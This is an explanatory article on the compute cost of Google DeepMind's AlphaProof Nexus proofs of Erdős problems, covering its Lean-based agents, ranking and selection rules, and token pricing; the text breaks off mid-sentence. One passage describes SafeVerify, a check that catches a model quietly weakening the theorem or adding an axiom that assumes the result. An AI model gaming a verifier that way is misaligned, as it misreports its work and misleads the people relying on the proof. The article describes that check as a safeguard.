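# The Few-Hundred-Dollar Compute Cost of AlphaProof Nexus's Erdős Proofs

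## What did Google DeepMind report in May 2026?

AlphaProof Nexus is an AI system that searches for proofs of mathematical statements. Google DeepMind built it around the large language model Gemini and an earlier theorem prover, AlphaProof. On 21 May 2026, Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues reported in *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* that the system had attempted 353 open problems from the collection of the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős and solved nine, or 2.5%. They give the cost in the abstract as "a few hundred dollars" per problem. They also reported proofs of 44 conjectures about integer sequences.

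The price covers inference, or running a trained model on a task, but not what Google spent on training the model. Language models read and write text in tokens, units about the size of a short word or part of one, and the companies that sell access to the models charge by the token. On a hard problem, the models draft part of a proof, read the computer's error messages, revise the draft and try again, using more tokens each round. Aarhus University, where the paper's co-author Gergely Bérczi works, describes runs of hours or days. Tsoukalas and colleagues calculated the dollar figure by multiplying the number of tokens by Google's standard prices.

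### Erdős's problems and Bloom's catalogue

Erdős (1913–1996) posed problems throughout his life and collected more than 1,000, according to Nature. Most take only a few lines to state. Many concern whole numbers, for example how large a set of them can be without containing some pattern, or how densely a set is spread along the number line. The problems vary widely in difficulty. Some have stayed open despite decades of work by specialists, and others mainly because few people had tried them.

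Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, runs ErdosProblems.com, which catalogues more than 1,200 of these problems, including solved ones. Each entry has a number, a statement, notes on what mathematicians have proved so far, and a discussion thread. A problem is listed as "open" if nobody involved with the site knows of a solution, though one sometimes turns up in an old paper that no one had connected with the problem.

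DeepMind's nine were not the first Erdős problems solved by AI. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) calls that problem the first recognised one that an AI system solved autonomously, with no earlier solution in the literature. Aristotle, a prover from the company Harmonic, produced a computer-checked proof of it in January 2026, working from an answer by OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro. DeepMind's contribution was scale. In a single run, it attempted every suitable problem available and counted the failures as well as the successes.

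### Lean and the 353 formal statements

Such a run needs a way to tell right proofs from wrong ones without a mathematician reading each attempt, because language models often write convincing arguments that contain errors. DeepMind therefore had its system write in Lean, a programming language for computer-checked proofs. Lean's kernel, a small core program, accepts a proof only if each step follows from the axioms and results already established. Where a proof has a gap, the author writes the word "sorry", and Lean keeps track of it. An open problem in Lean is a precisely worded theorem with "sorry" in place of a proof, and solving it means replacing "sorry" with a proof the kernel accepts.

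Lean cannot check whether the theorem matches the intended question. Specialists call a mismatch a misformalisation, and these errors are common because informal mathematics leaves much unstated. For example, a writer may leave out a trivial exception that human readers would assume, and a machine will then "solve" the problem by using that exception.

The statements came from Formal Conjectures, an open-source repository that DeepMind released in May 2025. Volunteers and DeepMind staff translate open problems into Lean, and human reviewers who know both Lean and the relevant mathematics check every contribution. Firsching, Lezeau and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Conjectures*, counted 7,559 statements in a later state of the repository, including 1,642 open research conjectures. Contributors had by then corrected 291 misformalisations, some of which were found because an automated prover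 had settled a supposedly hard problem. Sometimes the source was corrected too. For instance, attempts to formalise Erdős problem 978 showed that the catalogued question lacked several necessary conditions, and its informal wording was changed as a result.

DeepMind ran its system on all 353 statements of open Erdős problems that the repository held in early February 2026. Tsoukalas and colleagues stress that they made no selection of their own, which matters because picking promising problems could have raised the 2.5% success rate. The set is still not a representative sample of Erdős's problems, because contributors tend to formalise what Lean's mathematical library, Mathlib, can already express, a bias the paper acknowledges. The repository is also not independent of DeepMind, since Moritz Firsching and several others co-wrote both the repository's paper and this one.

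### The nine solved statements

DeepMind counted formal statements, and a single entry in Bloom's catalogue can give rise to several. The nine come from seven numbered entries.

| Statement | The question in plain words | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 12(i) | Take an infinite set in which no member divides the sum of two larger members. Can it contain at least some fixed multiple of √N of the numbers up to N, for all large N? | Yes |
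| 12(ii) | Is there one fixed c > 0 such that every set of this kind has fewer than N¹⁻ᶜ members up to N, for infinitely many N? | No |
| 26, variant | If the reciprocals of a sequence add up to infinity, can one always add a fixed number to every term so that the multiples of the new terms cover as near to all whole numbers as one likes? | No |
| 125 | Do the sums of two sets with restricted digits have positive lower density? | No |
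| 138, variant | Do the differences between successive van der Waerden numbers grow without limit? | Yes |
| 152 | In a set whose pairwise sums are all different, must the number of sums with no immediate neighbour grow without limit as the set grows? | Yes |
| 741(i) | If the pairwise sums from a set fill a positive share of the whole numbers, can one split the set so that the sums from each part do so too? | Yes |
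| 741(ii) | Is there a set that yields every whole number as a sum of two members, but that no one can split so that the sums from both parts have bounded gaps? | Yes |
| 846 | If every finite selection from an infinite set of points contains a fixed share with no three on a line, is the whole set a union of finitely many sets with no three on a line? | No |

The count of nine is generous. The paper notes that the answer to Problem 12(ii) implies the answer to 12(i). The system found both because the repository listed them separately, and the third question under the same entry remains open. Imre Ruzsa had already settled Erdős's original question in Problem 26 with a simple counterexample. DeepMind solved a different version, whose Lean file bears the name of another mathematician, Tenenbaum. Under Problem 138, the system settled a side question about van der Waerden numbers. The file for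 Problem 125 is labeled "variant" because it deals with one particular notion of density.

For Problem 741(i), the system first produced a valid Lean disproof of a version that used a strict definition of density. Bloom then observed that Erdős had probably meant a looser one, "positive upper density". The contributors amended the statement, and the system proved the amended version.

### Problem 125 step by step

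The set A contains all sums of different powers of 3 and begins 0, 1, 3, 4, 9, 10, 12, 13, 27. In base 3, these numbers use only the digits 0 and 1. The set B is the corresponding set for base 4 and begins 0, 1, 4, 5, 16, 17, 20, 21, 64. The sums of a member of A and a member of B cover every whole number up to 61, miss 62 and 63, and resume at 64. What share of the whole numbers do these sums cover in the long run?

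The set of sums has positive lower density if, for all large N, the fraction of numbers below N that are sums stays above some fixed positive level. If that fraction keeps dropping arbitrarily close to zero as N grows, the lower density is zero.

The problem goes back to a 1996 paper by Burr, Erdős, Graham and Li, and Erdős conjectured that the density is positive. *On sums of distinct powers of 3 and 4* (Hasler and Melfi, 2024) proved that the number of sums up to x grows at least as fast as x to the power 0.97777. This is almost as fast as x itself, but it doesn't settle whether the density is positive. Hasler and Melfi had also shown that the lower density is at most about 0.70.

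AlphaProof Nexus proved that it is zero. The gap at 62 and 63 shows the idea. Using powers of 3 up to 27, the largest member of A is 40. Using powers of 4 up to 16, the largest member of B is 21. These add up to 61, and the next powers, 64 and 81, are too large to fill the gap. In general, the members of A below 3ᵏ are less than half of 3ᵏ, and the members of B below 4ᵐ are less than a third of 4ᵐ. If 3ᵏ and 4ᵐ are nearly equal and M is the smaller one, the sums reach only about 1/2 + 1/3 = 5/6 of M, which leaves the last sixth empty.

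The same hole recurs all along the number line. The proof divides the line into blocks of length M, numbered from zero. When a member of A is added to a member of B, their high digits determine which block the sum lands in, and their low digits determine its position within the block, apart from a small error that shrinks as 3ᵏ and 4ᵐ get closer. So each block has an empty stretch at its end. Any block that contains a sum must also have a number that is itself a sum of a member of A and a member of B, so blocks 62 and 63 are entirely empty. The fraction covered up to M × N is therefore at most the fraction covered up to N, multiplied by a factor below 1. The proof uses 0.99 for this factor, which is cruder than 5/6 but sufficient.

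The proof finishes by repeating this step. Because the ratio of the logarithms of 4 and 3 is irrational, there are always larger powers of 3 and 4 whose ratio is as close to 1 as the argument requires. Each repetition multiplies the fraction by at most 0.99, so after r repetitions it is at most 0.99ʳ, which tends to zero.

This refutes the conjecture of positive density in its strict sense, but readers on Bloom's site pointed out that two possibilities remain. The covered fraction may tend to zero, or it may keep recovering between the dips, in which case the set has no density.

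### How much the results mattered

The proof for Problem 125 uses a well-chosen scale and a standard fact about approximating irrational numbers, and needs no new theory. The proof for Problem 138 is even shorter. The van der Waerden number W(k) is the smallest N such that, however the numbers from 1 to N are coloured red and blue, some k equally spaced numbers share a colour. The proof starts with a colouring of the first W(k) − 1 numbers in which no k equally spaced numbers share a colour, then adds k more numbers one at a time. Each new number is red unless that would complete a red run of k + 1 equally spaced numbers, in which case it is blue. This could fail only if a red run and a blue run, each of length k, would both continue onto the same new number. Each run would have to include a previously added number, so its step would be less than k. Counting back from the new number, the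 two runs would then share a member, which would have to be both red and blue. Hence W(k + 1) is at least W(k) + k, and the difference W(k + 1) − W(k) grows without limit.

A short proof can still be hard to find. The two questions in Problem 12 date from 1970, and several mathematicians had published partial results on them. After DeepMind shared its solutions, it turned out that a small change to a construction in the original 1970 paper would have answered both. For Problem 846, an internal OpenAI model found the result independently, and readers of Bloom's site noticed that it also follows from an argument by Reiher, Rödl and Sales. For both problems, the system supplied an answer that was within reach of existing work but that nobody had written down.

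The team posted several of the proofs in the relevant threads on Bloom's site and released the paper as a preprint on 21 May. *Science* published the peer-reviewed version in October 2026, with the count of nine unchanged. By then, other mathematical results involving AI had been announced. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, OpenAI announced on 20 May, the day before DeepMind's preprint, that an AI had disproved the unit distance conjecture, a much better-known question of Erdős's. In July the mathematician Levent Alpöge presented a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing problem in algebra, which he had found with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.

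When the *Science* article appeared, the Science Media Center Germany, which gathers expert comment for journalists, asked three mathematicians for their views. In *KI in der Mathematik*, Schmitt, Thom and Nikolaus (2026) saw clear progress in AI but did not think the systems so far could replace human mathematicians. Johannes Schmitt, of ETH Zurich, said he was not an expert in the fields concerned, but his impression of the mathematical community's reaction was that some of DeepMind's solutions were real advances on small questions that human researchers had tried and failed to solve. Others, he said, were only partial or paralleled existing literature that no one had recognised as a route to a proof.

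Schmitt called the work an interesting data point for May 2026 but much less relevant than the proofs OpenAI and Anthropic published later in the year. The gap has widened since he spoke. Laura Schmitt's *Macht KI bald Mathematik ohne Menschen?* (2026) describes the news on 20 November that Anthropic's AI had helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which the article calls the hardest open problem in mathematics. DeepMind's nine proofs no longer show how hard a problem AI can solve. But few of the more famous results came from a run over a fixed list of problems with a stated number of failures and a stated cost.

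Schmitt had only praise for how DeepMind released its proofs, because the team supplied each one both in Lean and in ordinary mathematical prose that people wrote from the AI's solution. AlphaProof Nexus is not publicly available, so mathematicians outside the company can check its proofs but cannot run the system themselves.

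## What does the money buy when the system works on a problem?

Most of the money pays for text that Gemini reads and writes. The rest pays for time on the chips that run AlphaProof, the older theorem prover, which DeepMind accounted for separately. How much text a search needs depends on the software around the model, and Tsoukalas and colleagues built four versions of it. Agent A, the basic agent, gives Gemini a Lean file and Lean's feedback on each edit. Agent B also lets Gemini call AlphaProof. Agent C has no AlphaProof, but it keeps a shared pool of partial proofs and works mainly on the most promising ones. Agent D, the full-featured agent, has both AlphaProof and the shared pool, and DeepMind ran it on all 353 problems.

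### The basic agent

For Problem 125, the search starts from the Lean file containing the unproved theorem, with markers around the part that the model may change. The file goes to several subagents, which are copies of Gemini 3.1 Pro working on the same problem. A subagent edits the file by specifying a passage to find and the text to replace it with. This costs less than writing out the whole file, because text a model writes costs more than text it reads. The software then compiles the file and sends Lean's messages back to the subagent. If the subagent has cited a lemma that Mathlib does not contain, for example, Lean reports an error at that line and the subagent tries something else. An episode is one such conversation, including all its edits and error messages.

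The model can split the theorem into smaller claims and leave a "sorry" under each, instead of writing the proof from top to bottom. For Problem 125, one claim might be that some power of 3 and some power of 4 lie as close together as the argument requires, and another that the sums leave a gap just below them. Lean can then confirm that the smaller claims together imply the theorem, before the model has proved any of them.

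When the subagent ends the episode, a program called SafeVerify checks the file against the original statement, because a file can compile without proving that statement. For example, the model could have changed the theorem into an easier one or added an axiom that assumes the result. If the file passes and has no gaps, the search is over. If it passes but has gaps, the subagent writes a comment in the file about what it has learned, and the next episode continues from there. If it fails, the subagent goes back to the previous version. The tokens from that episode still cost money, although the proof is no further along.

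Only the file passes from one episode to the next. Each episode therefore starts with a short prompt, which keeps the cost down, but the model loses any idea it didn't write into the file. Programmers call this a "Ralph loop", after a 2025 blog post in which Geoffrey Huntley named it for Ralph Wiggum from *The Simpsons*.

The basic agent's subagents all start from the same file and share nothing afterwards, so several may use their tokens on the same dead end. As soon as one finds a proof, the software stops the others. The instructions also encourage spending by telling the model to use its tools exhaustively and to work as if there were no next session. They also mention George Dantzig, who solved two open problems in statistics because he thought they were homework.

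### AlphaProof as a tool

Many gaps in a Lean proof, such as an inequality between two explicit expressions, are routine for a mathematician but tedious to fill. In agents B and D, Gemini can pass these gaps to AlphaProof. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes how AlphaProof works. Its core is a neural network with 3 billion parameters, which learned by attempting millions of Lean problems. Given a goal, the network proposes tactics, short Lean commands that each advance the proof one step, and estimates how much work would remain after each step. A search program tries the tactics in Lean, builds a tree of the resulting positions and mostly explores the branches that look best.

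When Gemini calls the tool, the software sends AlphaProof all the open gaps in the file. For each gap, AlphaProof returns a proof, a disproof or no result. A disproof is useful too, because Gemini can drop the false claim instead of using more episodes on it. In Tsoukalas and colleagues' example for Problem 125, AlphaProof proved three of four goals in one call and all six goals in a later one.

DeepMind kept these searches small, typically allowing AlphaProof 400 simulations per goal. A simulation is one pass down the tree to a new position. The limit keeps the system from stalling on goals that are too hard or make no sense. Even with only 300 simulations per problem, the fully trained AlphaProof solved about 30% of past problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils, in tests by Hubert and colleagues.

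### A shared pool of partial proofs

In agents C and D, the subagents now save their partial proofs in a shared database, and any of them can continue from another's work. Part of the software comes from AlphaEvolve, an earlier DeepMind system that improves computer programs by repeatedly modifying the best ones found so far.

AlphaEvolve can measure how good a program is, for example by timing it, but partial proofs have no such measure. Lean can check whether a file compiles and whether the proof is complete, but not which of 50 incomplete proofs is closest to success. DeepMind therefore used a second, cheaper model, Gemini 3.0 Flash, to rate them. Each rater receives seven partial proofs and ranks them from best to worst while the provers continue their own episodes.

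The raters are instructed to judge a partial proof first on its overall strategy and second on the quality of its remaining gaps. A gap is acceptable if it covers a standard technical step, but not if it covers the main idea of the proof. A partial proof with routine gaps should rank above one with no gaps but a dead-end strategy, even if AlphaProof failed to fill the routine gaps.

The software turns the rankings into Elo ratings like those of chess players. It assumes that each partial proof has a hidden strength λ, and that its chance of coming first in a group is λ divided by the sum of all the strengths in the group. From the rankings so far it estimates λ for every partial proof and calculates

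Elo = 1200 + 400 × log₁₀ λ.

If one partial proof is ten times as strong as another, its rating is 400 points higher, and the raters should rank it higher about ten times out of eleven. Ranking seven partial proofs gives 21 pairwise comparisons, so a single call to the cheaper model provides a lot of information.

### Where the next episode starts

Before each episode, the software has to choose a partial proof to continue from. Always taking the one with the highest rating would be risky, because the raters can be wrong and ten subagents could end up repeating one another's work. The full-featured agent takes the 64 partial proofs with the highest ratings, rescales those ratings to run from 0 to 1, and gives each partial proof a score:

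score = q + c × √(ΣV) / (v + 1)

Here q is the rescaled rating, v is the number of earlier episodes that started from this partial proof, and ΣV is the total number of such starts across all 64. The constant c, which DeepMind set at 0.2 after some experiments, controls the weight of the second term. The rule is called P-UCB, short for "Predictor + Upper Confidence Bound".

The first term favours partial proofs with high ratings. The second gives a bonus to those the subagents have rarely tried, and it shrinks with every visit. Suppose there have been 400 visits in total, so the bonus is 4 / (v + 1). A partial proof with the top rating of 1.0 and 39 visits scores 1.1. Another with a rating of 0.6 and 4 visits scores 1.4, so the software ranks it higher. Four more visits without a better rating would reduce its score to about 1.05, and the first would then rank higher.

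The bonus is large for partial proofs that have not been visited. Once the top 64 have more than 100 visits in total, any with no visits scores higher than every one that has been visited, whatever their ratings. Each new partial proof that enters the top 64 therefore gets at least one episode before the search returns to those already visited, unless a stronger new one displaces it first.

The software also picks two other partial proofs as inspiration and puts AlphaProof's feedback on them into the prompt. It sometimes adds a randomly chosen instruction, such as to break the open goals into smaller ones or to try a completely new approach. These additions make the prompt longer, and so more expensive, than the basic agent's.

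After the episode, a quick check confirms that the theorem is unchanged. The software then looks up each remaining gap in a store of subgoals that AlphaProof has already proved or disproved for any of the subagents. It identifies a subgoal by a digital fingerprint of the goal and all the assumptions available at that point, so only an exact match counts. When it finds a match, it reuses the result, so AlphaProof works only on new subgoals. If no gaps remain after this, the proof goes to SafeVerify for the final check. Otherwise, the file goes into the pool with a note on each subgoal.

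### When the search stops

The full-featured agent runs ten subagents at once. In each episode, a subagent can make up to 90 edits and call AlphaProof up to five times. DeepMind allowed at most 3,000 episodes per problem, an average of 300 per subagent. That allows up to 270,000 edits and 15,000 AlphaProof calls. There could be more AlphaProof searches than calls, because one call can cover several gaps and the software submits any new gaps after the episode. When Tsoukalas and colleagues later compared the agents, they also stopped every run after 48 hours.

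None of these limits is set in dollars. An episode with three edits costs far less than one with 90, but each counts as one episode towards the 3,000-episode limit. DeepMind could therefore work out the cost of a search only afterwards, from the tokens used.

### From tokens to dollars

The price formula distinguishes three kinds of tokens. A language model has no memory of its own between one turn and the next, so the software sends it the whole conversation each time. The part that the model has not processed before is new input. The part that it processed on an earlier turn, and that Google's servers have kept in a prepared form, is cached input and costs much less. Output is everything the model writes, including the reasoning, or "thoughts", that it produces before an edit. The cost of running one kind of model is then

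cost = new input × its price + cached input × its price + output × its price.

Tsoukalas and colleagues apply this once to the provers and once to the raters, then add the two amounts. They count thoughts as output when the model writes them and again as input when they become part of a later prompt.

In May 2026, Google charged developers these standard rates for a million tokens of text, with the Gemini 3.1 Pro rates applying to prompts of up to 200,000 tokens:

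| Kind of token | Gemini 3.1 Pro (provers) | Gemini 3 Flash (raters) |
|---|---|---|
| New input | $2.00 | $0.50 |
| Cached input | $0.20 | $0.05 |
| Output | $12.00 | $3.00 |

The raters' model costs a quarter as much as the provers' model in every row. Google still charged the same prices for Gemini 3.1 Pro in August.

An example with invented token counts shows how the cost builds up. Suppose an episode has 30 turns and begins with a 20,000-token prompt. On each turn the model writes 1,500 tokens, mostly reasoning, and Lean's output adds 500. From the second turn on, the model reads these 2,000 new tokens each time and gets the rest of the conversation from the cache.

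| Kind of token | Invented count | Price per million | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| New input | 78,000 | $2.00 | $0.156 |
| Cached input | 1,392,000 | $0.20 | $0.278 |
| Output | 45,000 | $12.00 | $0.540 |
| Total | 1,515,000 | | $0.974 |

Output makes up 3% of the tokens but more than half of the cost. Most of the tokens come from rereading the same conversation. Without the discount for cached input, the episode would cost about $3.48.

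Longer episodes cost more per turn because the model has to process a growing conversation each time. Tripling the length of the same episode to 90 turns would quadruple its cost to about $3.90. Starting a new episode with a short prompt avoids some of this expense.

The raters add little to the cost. A rating call with 60,000 tokens of new input, enough for seven partial proofs and the instructions, and 3,000 tokens of output would cost about 4 cents. A search with 300 episodes of 30 turns each and 300 such ratings would cost about $304, including $12 for the raters. A real search could reach the same total with fewer, longer episodes or many short ones.

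DeepMind's calculation leaves out two parts of Google's price list, which could make the result too low. For prompts of more than 200,000 tokens, Google charges $4.00 for new input, $0.40 for cached input and $18.00 for output, but the paper uses the lower rates throughout. The last prompt in the invented 90-turn episode has 198,000 tokens, so slightly longer replies would have taken it over the threshold. Google also charges $4.50 per million cached tokens per hour for storage, which the formula does not include. How much either omission matters depends on how long the real prompts were and how the system used the cache.

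A customer might also pay less than the standard price, because Google charges half price for input and output that it can process in batches or at lower priority. An agent that waits for an answer before each edit would probably run more slowly that way. Tsoukalas and colleagues chose dollars as their unit because the price shows how hard it would be for others to reproduce the work, so the figure is closer to a customer's bill than to Google's expenses for electricity and chips. It excludes the cost of the ordinary computers that compile the Lean files.

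### AlphaProof's separate bill

The token formula does not include AlphaProof, which runs on TPUs, the chips that Google designs for AI. Tsoukalas and colleagues put its use at about 27.5 TPU hours, or $60, per problem on v6e chips. A TPU hour is one chip running for one hour. Their cost graphs leave this amount out, and they found that including it would not change their comparison of the agents beyond the margin of error. It would still add a fifth to a $300 Gemini bill.

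The estimate works out to about $2.18 per TPU hour, which is in line with what customers pay. In April 2026, Google Cloud's *Cloud Tensor Processing Units (TPUs)* listed the same chip, under the name Trillium, from $2.70 an hour. With a commitment, the price started at $1.89 for one year or $1.22 for three. At those rates, 27.5 hours would cost about $74, $52 or $34.

The cost is this low because DeepMind used AlphaProof in its cheaper mode, in which the network searches for a proof without further training. In the more expensive mode, which Hubert and colleagues call test-time reinforcement learning, AlphaProof first trains on the problem at hand. A language model generates many variants of the problem, such as special cases and generalisations. AlphaProof tries to prove or disprove them and learns from the results, as it did in its original training. It can then often find a proof that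 it couldn't find before. At the 2024 Olympiad, AlphaProof needed two to three days of this training for each of the three problems it solved.

Hubert and colleagues tested both modes on past Olympiad problems, leaving out geometry, and on problems from the Putnam competition for undergraduates. They measured computing time on v6e chips too, so the rate of $2.18 per hour gives a rough idea of the cost in dollars:

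| Mode | Computing time per problem | Rough cost | Olympiad problems solved | Putnam problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search only | 2 TPU minutes | $0.07 | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| Search only | 12 TPU hours | $26 | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| Test-time training | 50 TPU days | $2,600 | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| Test-time training | 500 TPU days | $26,000 | 58.3% | 56.1% |

The dollar amounts are converted from computing times; Hubert and colleagues did not report them. At Google Cloud's listed rates, 500 TPU days would cost between about $15,000 and $32,000, depending on how long the customer commits to renting. The computing times are averages over all the problems in a test, solved or not, and exclude AlphaProof's original training.

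Going from 12 TPU hours to 500 TPU days multiplies the cost by a thousand and raises the share of solved problems by about 15 percentage points. That may be worth it for a handful of competition problems, but at the same rough rate, 500 TPU days on each of the 353 Erdős problems would have cost more than $9 million. Tsoukalas and colleagues also gave AlphaProof alone about 64 TPU hours, or roughly $140, for each of the nine statements that the full system had solved, and it proved none of them. In AlphaProof Nexus, Gemini breaks the problem into pieces that a short search can handle, and DeepMind chose to spend most of its computing budget on that step.

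## How was the figure measured, and what happens when failures are counted?

DeepMind's cost charts come from reruns on nine statements, not from the original sweep of all 353. After the full-featured agent had proved those nine, Tsoukalas and colleagues ran all four agents on them again, many times each, and calculated what the successful attempts had cost. The "few hundred dollars" per problem in the abstract fits these reruns. The figure leaves out both the searches on the 344 statements that the system failed to prove and the failed attempts on the nine that it could prove.

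### Rerunning the nine solved statements

The full-featured agent and agent C each made ten attempts at each statement, with ten subagents per attempt. The subagents in agents A and B work independently, so DeepMind could run them separately and combine the results afterwards. Agents A and B each made 100 attempts per statement, with one subagent per attempt. The comparison used at least 3,600 subagents in total, slightly more than the 3,530 needed to run the full-featured agent once on every statement in the sweep.

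The researchers then sorted the single-subagent attempts into groups, to simulate K subagents working side by side. With K = 10, the 100 attempts form ten groups of ten. A group succeeds if any of its members finds a proof, and the solve rate is the share of groups that succeed. (The paper's text gives the size of a group as 100/K, but the charts label each group by the number of attempts in it, and only that reading fits a team of K subagents.)

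For each successful group, DeepMind added up what all the members had spent by the time of the first proof. Suppose one member of a group of three finds a proof after six hours, having spent $40, while the other two have spent $35 and $45. In a real run the software would stop all three at that point, so the proof would cost $120.

The charts show the cost per success, which is the average spending on the attempts that succeeded. This average includes the spending of unsuccessful subagents if another subagent in their group found a proof. If a group has three subagents and all of them fail, it lowers the solve rate but doesn't change the average cost. For the full-featured agent, a whole attempt with its ten subagents counts as one group, so the average excludes a failed attempt however much it cost.

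### What the successful attempts cost

The full-featured agent found a proof in 72 of its 90 attempts, but the successes were spread unevenly:

| Statement | Successful attempts out of ten | Mean cost of a success |
|---|---|---|
| 741(ii) | 10 | under $25 |
| 26, variant | 10 | under $300 |
| 846 | 10 | under $350 |
| 741(i) | 9 | under $350 |
| 138, variant | 10 | under $400 |
| 12(ii) | 9 | under $450 |
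| 12(i) | 8 | under $700 |
| 125 | 5 | under $800 |
| 152 | 1 | under $1,200 |

DeepMind published the costs as charts, without a table of values. The last column gives an upper limit taken from each chart's scale. Because each chart covers all four agents, the full-featured agent's mean may be well below that limit.

*h1* (Moalla, Rammal and colleagues, 2026) presents a simple proof-writing agent developed at Meta and compares it with DeepMind's agents using DeepMind's published data points. It reports that DeepMind's full-featured agent averaged $317 per success, with a solve rate of 76%, on statements 12(i), 12(ii), 26, 138 and 152. Adding the $60 for AlphaProof, which the charts omit, brings the average to about $377.

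This average gives every statement equal weight, so the single success on 152 counts as much as all ten on 138 combined. Pooling the successes would have given the easier statements more weight. Costs ranged from under $25 to several hundred dollars, so the choice of weights affects the average, and "a few hundred dollars" describes the group only roughly.

Costs also varied between attempts at the same statement. In DeepMind's chart of individual successes, which covers all four agents, some proofs cost well over $1,000. Tsoukalas and colleagues found the variation especially large on problems 12(ii) and 152, and they attribute it to randomness in the agents. Given the same file, the same model may find a workable idea in an early episode or only after many failed ones.

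The full-featured agent proved statement 152 in the sweep but then failed in nine of ten reruns, so its cost on this statement comes from a single attempt. The conditions may have differed, since the reruns stopped after 48 hours and the limit DeepMind gives for the sweep is 3,000 episodes. But if the real chance of success is close to 10%, the sweep was lucky, and ten statements of the same difficulty would on average yield one proof and nine failures. The system may therefore be able to prove some of the 344 unsolved statements, and a second sweep might solve a slightly different set.

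### Counting failed attempts on a solvable problem

A customer who wants a proof of statement 152 also has to pay for the failed attempts. Assume the attempts are independent and the customer repeats them until one succeeds. Let p be the solve rate, S the average cost of a successful attempt, F the average cost of a failed one, and E the expected total spending.

With probability p, the first attempt succeeds and costs S. With probability 1 − p, it fails and costs F, and the customer is back at the start with an expected E still to pay. This gives

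E = p × S + (1 − p) × (F + E),

and solving for E gives

E = S + ((1 − p) / p) × F.

The fraction (1 − p) / p is the expected number of failures before the first success. At a 90% solve rate it is about 0.11, so the correction is small unless failures are very expensive. The customer pays for an average of one failure per success at 50%, and nine at 10%.

DeepMind has not published F for these reruns. The following table shows the size of the correction for two possible failure costs if a success costs $300 on every statement. It includes only the four statements or pairs of statements on which the full-featured agent sometimes failed.

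| Statement | Failures per success | Total if a failure costs $300 | Total if a failure costs $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12(ii) and 741(i), each | 0.11 | $333 | $411 |
| 12(i) | 0.25 | $375 | $550 |
| 125 | 1 | $600 | $1,300 |
| 152 | 9 | $3,000 | $9,300 |

Counting failed attempts hardly changes the cost for most of the nine statements. Reproducing all nine proofs with the full-featured agent would take 19.5 attempts on average, ten of them on statement 152. At $300 per attempt, the total would be about $5,800, or $650 per proof. That is about twice the cost when only successful attempts are counted, but still a few hundred dollars.

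Ten attempts give only a loose estimate of a solve rate. For one success in ten, a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.3% to 45%. Problem 152 could therefore average anywhere from just over one failure per success to several hundred. Even ten successes out of ten are compatible with a true solve rate of around 70%.

Moalla and colleagues measured their own agent's cost both with and without failed attempts. On the same five statements, using the same Gemini model, single attempts with h1 succeeded 82.5% of the time. Successful attempts cost $121 on average, and all attempts, including failures, averaged $138. Because failed attempts cost money without producing a proof, the expected cost per proof is higher, at about $167 ($138 divided by 0.825).

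The two averages also give an estimate of F. If the 82.5% of attempts that succeeded cost an average of $121, and all attempts together averaged $138, the 17.5% that failed must have averaged about $220, nearly twice as much as the successes. This is only approximate, because the calculation treats five statements of different difficulty as one.

Costs in this field are hard to compare because research groups count failures differently. Some publish the total for a whole campaign, and others publish the average over solved problems. Moalla and colleagues give an example from their results on the twelve problems of the 2025 Putnam. With Claude Opus 4.7 and up to four attempts per problem, h1 solved all twelve at $105.82 per problem. The figure was $29.01 when they took the best of six attempts and counted only the successful ones.

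### Why failures tend to cost more than successes

A search stops when it finds a proof or reaches a limit on money, time or episodes. When all attempts have the same spending limit, a successful search can cost any amount up to that limit, while a failed one normally uses all of it. The average cost of the successes therefore includes only searches that stopped early.

In the *FrontierMath Erdős* benchmark, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) gave several AI models one attempt at each of 68 open problems that Bloom had chosen for their interest and difficulty. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two, for $218 and $247. Its other attempts were supposed to stop at $300, but the software measured spending at another model's lower prices, so the failed attempts that reached the limit actually cost $545 to $572. Each cost more than twice as much as either success, and would still have cost more if the limit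 had worked.

The gap can be much wider on easier collections. In *OEIS Open* (Adamczewski, 2026), three models attempted 492 conjectures about integer sequences, with a limit of $50 per conjecture. Their successes cost $6 to $10 on average, depending on the model. Unsuccessful attempts usually ended at the spending limit, so a typical failure cost five to eight times as much as a success.

Moalla and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they ran h1 with Claude Opus 4.7 on 23 theorems at the level of a doctoral qualifying exam. The agent proved nine, at an average cost of $43.92. On one theorem in group theory, eleven failed attempts cost a total of $6,000, or about $545 each.

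A simple model shows how strongly the limit can shape the cost per success. Suppose that each dollar spent on a problem has the same small chance of producing a proof, regardless of how much has been spent before, and that every attempt stops at $1,000. Let M be the average spending per proof when failures count. Under these assumptions, the share of attempts that succeed is

p = 1 − e^(−1000/M).

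Rearranging the earlier correction gives the average cost of a success:

S = M − ((1 − p) / p) × 1000.

The results for four levels of difficulty are:

| Average spending per proof, failures included | Share of attempts that succeed | Average cost of a success |
|---|---|---|
| $300 | 96% | $263 |
| $1,000 | 63% | $418 |
| $10,000 | 10% | $492 |
| $100,000 | 1% | $499 |

The spending per proof rises more than 300-fold from the top row to the bottom, but the cost of a successful attempt less than doubles. On very hard problems, the rare successes are spread evenly between zero and the limit, so they cost about half the limit on average. A successful attempt can therefore cost a few hundred dollars whether the problem is easy or 99 of 100 attempts at it fail, and the solve rate is what distinguishes the two cases.

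Real searches are less regular than this. The full-featured agent builds on earlier partial proofs, which may improve its chances as a search continues, but it can also spend hundreds of episodes on an approach that fails. Some failures may be cheap, for example if the software crashes early or a researcher stops a search that seems hopeless. Moalla and colleagues stopped some of their runs by hand when further spending seemed unreasonable. If many of DeepMind's searches ended this way, its failures could have been cheaper than its successes, although the usual stopping rules would tend to make failures more expensive.

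### What the 353 searches may have cost

The nine statements in the reruns were already known to be solvable. During the sweep, DeepMind did not know which of the 353 statements would yield a proof, so it had to pay for searches on all of them. Tsoukalas and colleagues acknowledge that their reported costs "do not capture the full cost of discovery" and describe the search for tractable problems as a significant computational investment, but the May preprint gives no total for it. Moalla and colleagues, writing at the end of October, left DeepMind's agents out of their charts of spending that counted failed attempts, because the costs of the failed reruns were not available either.

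The full cost per solved problem is all the inference spending in the sweep divided by the number of problems solved. With nine successes and 344 failures, this is

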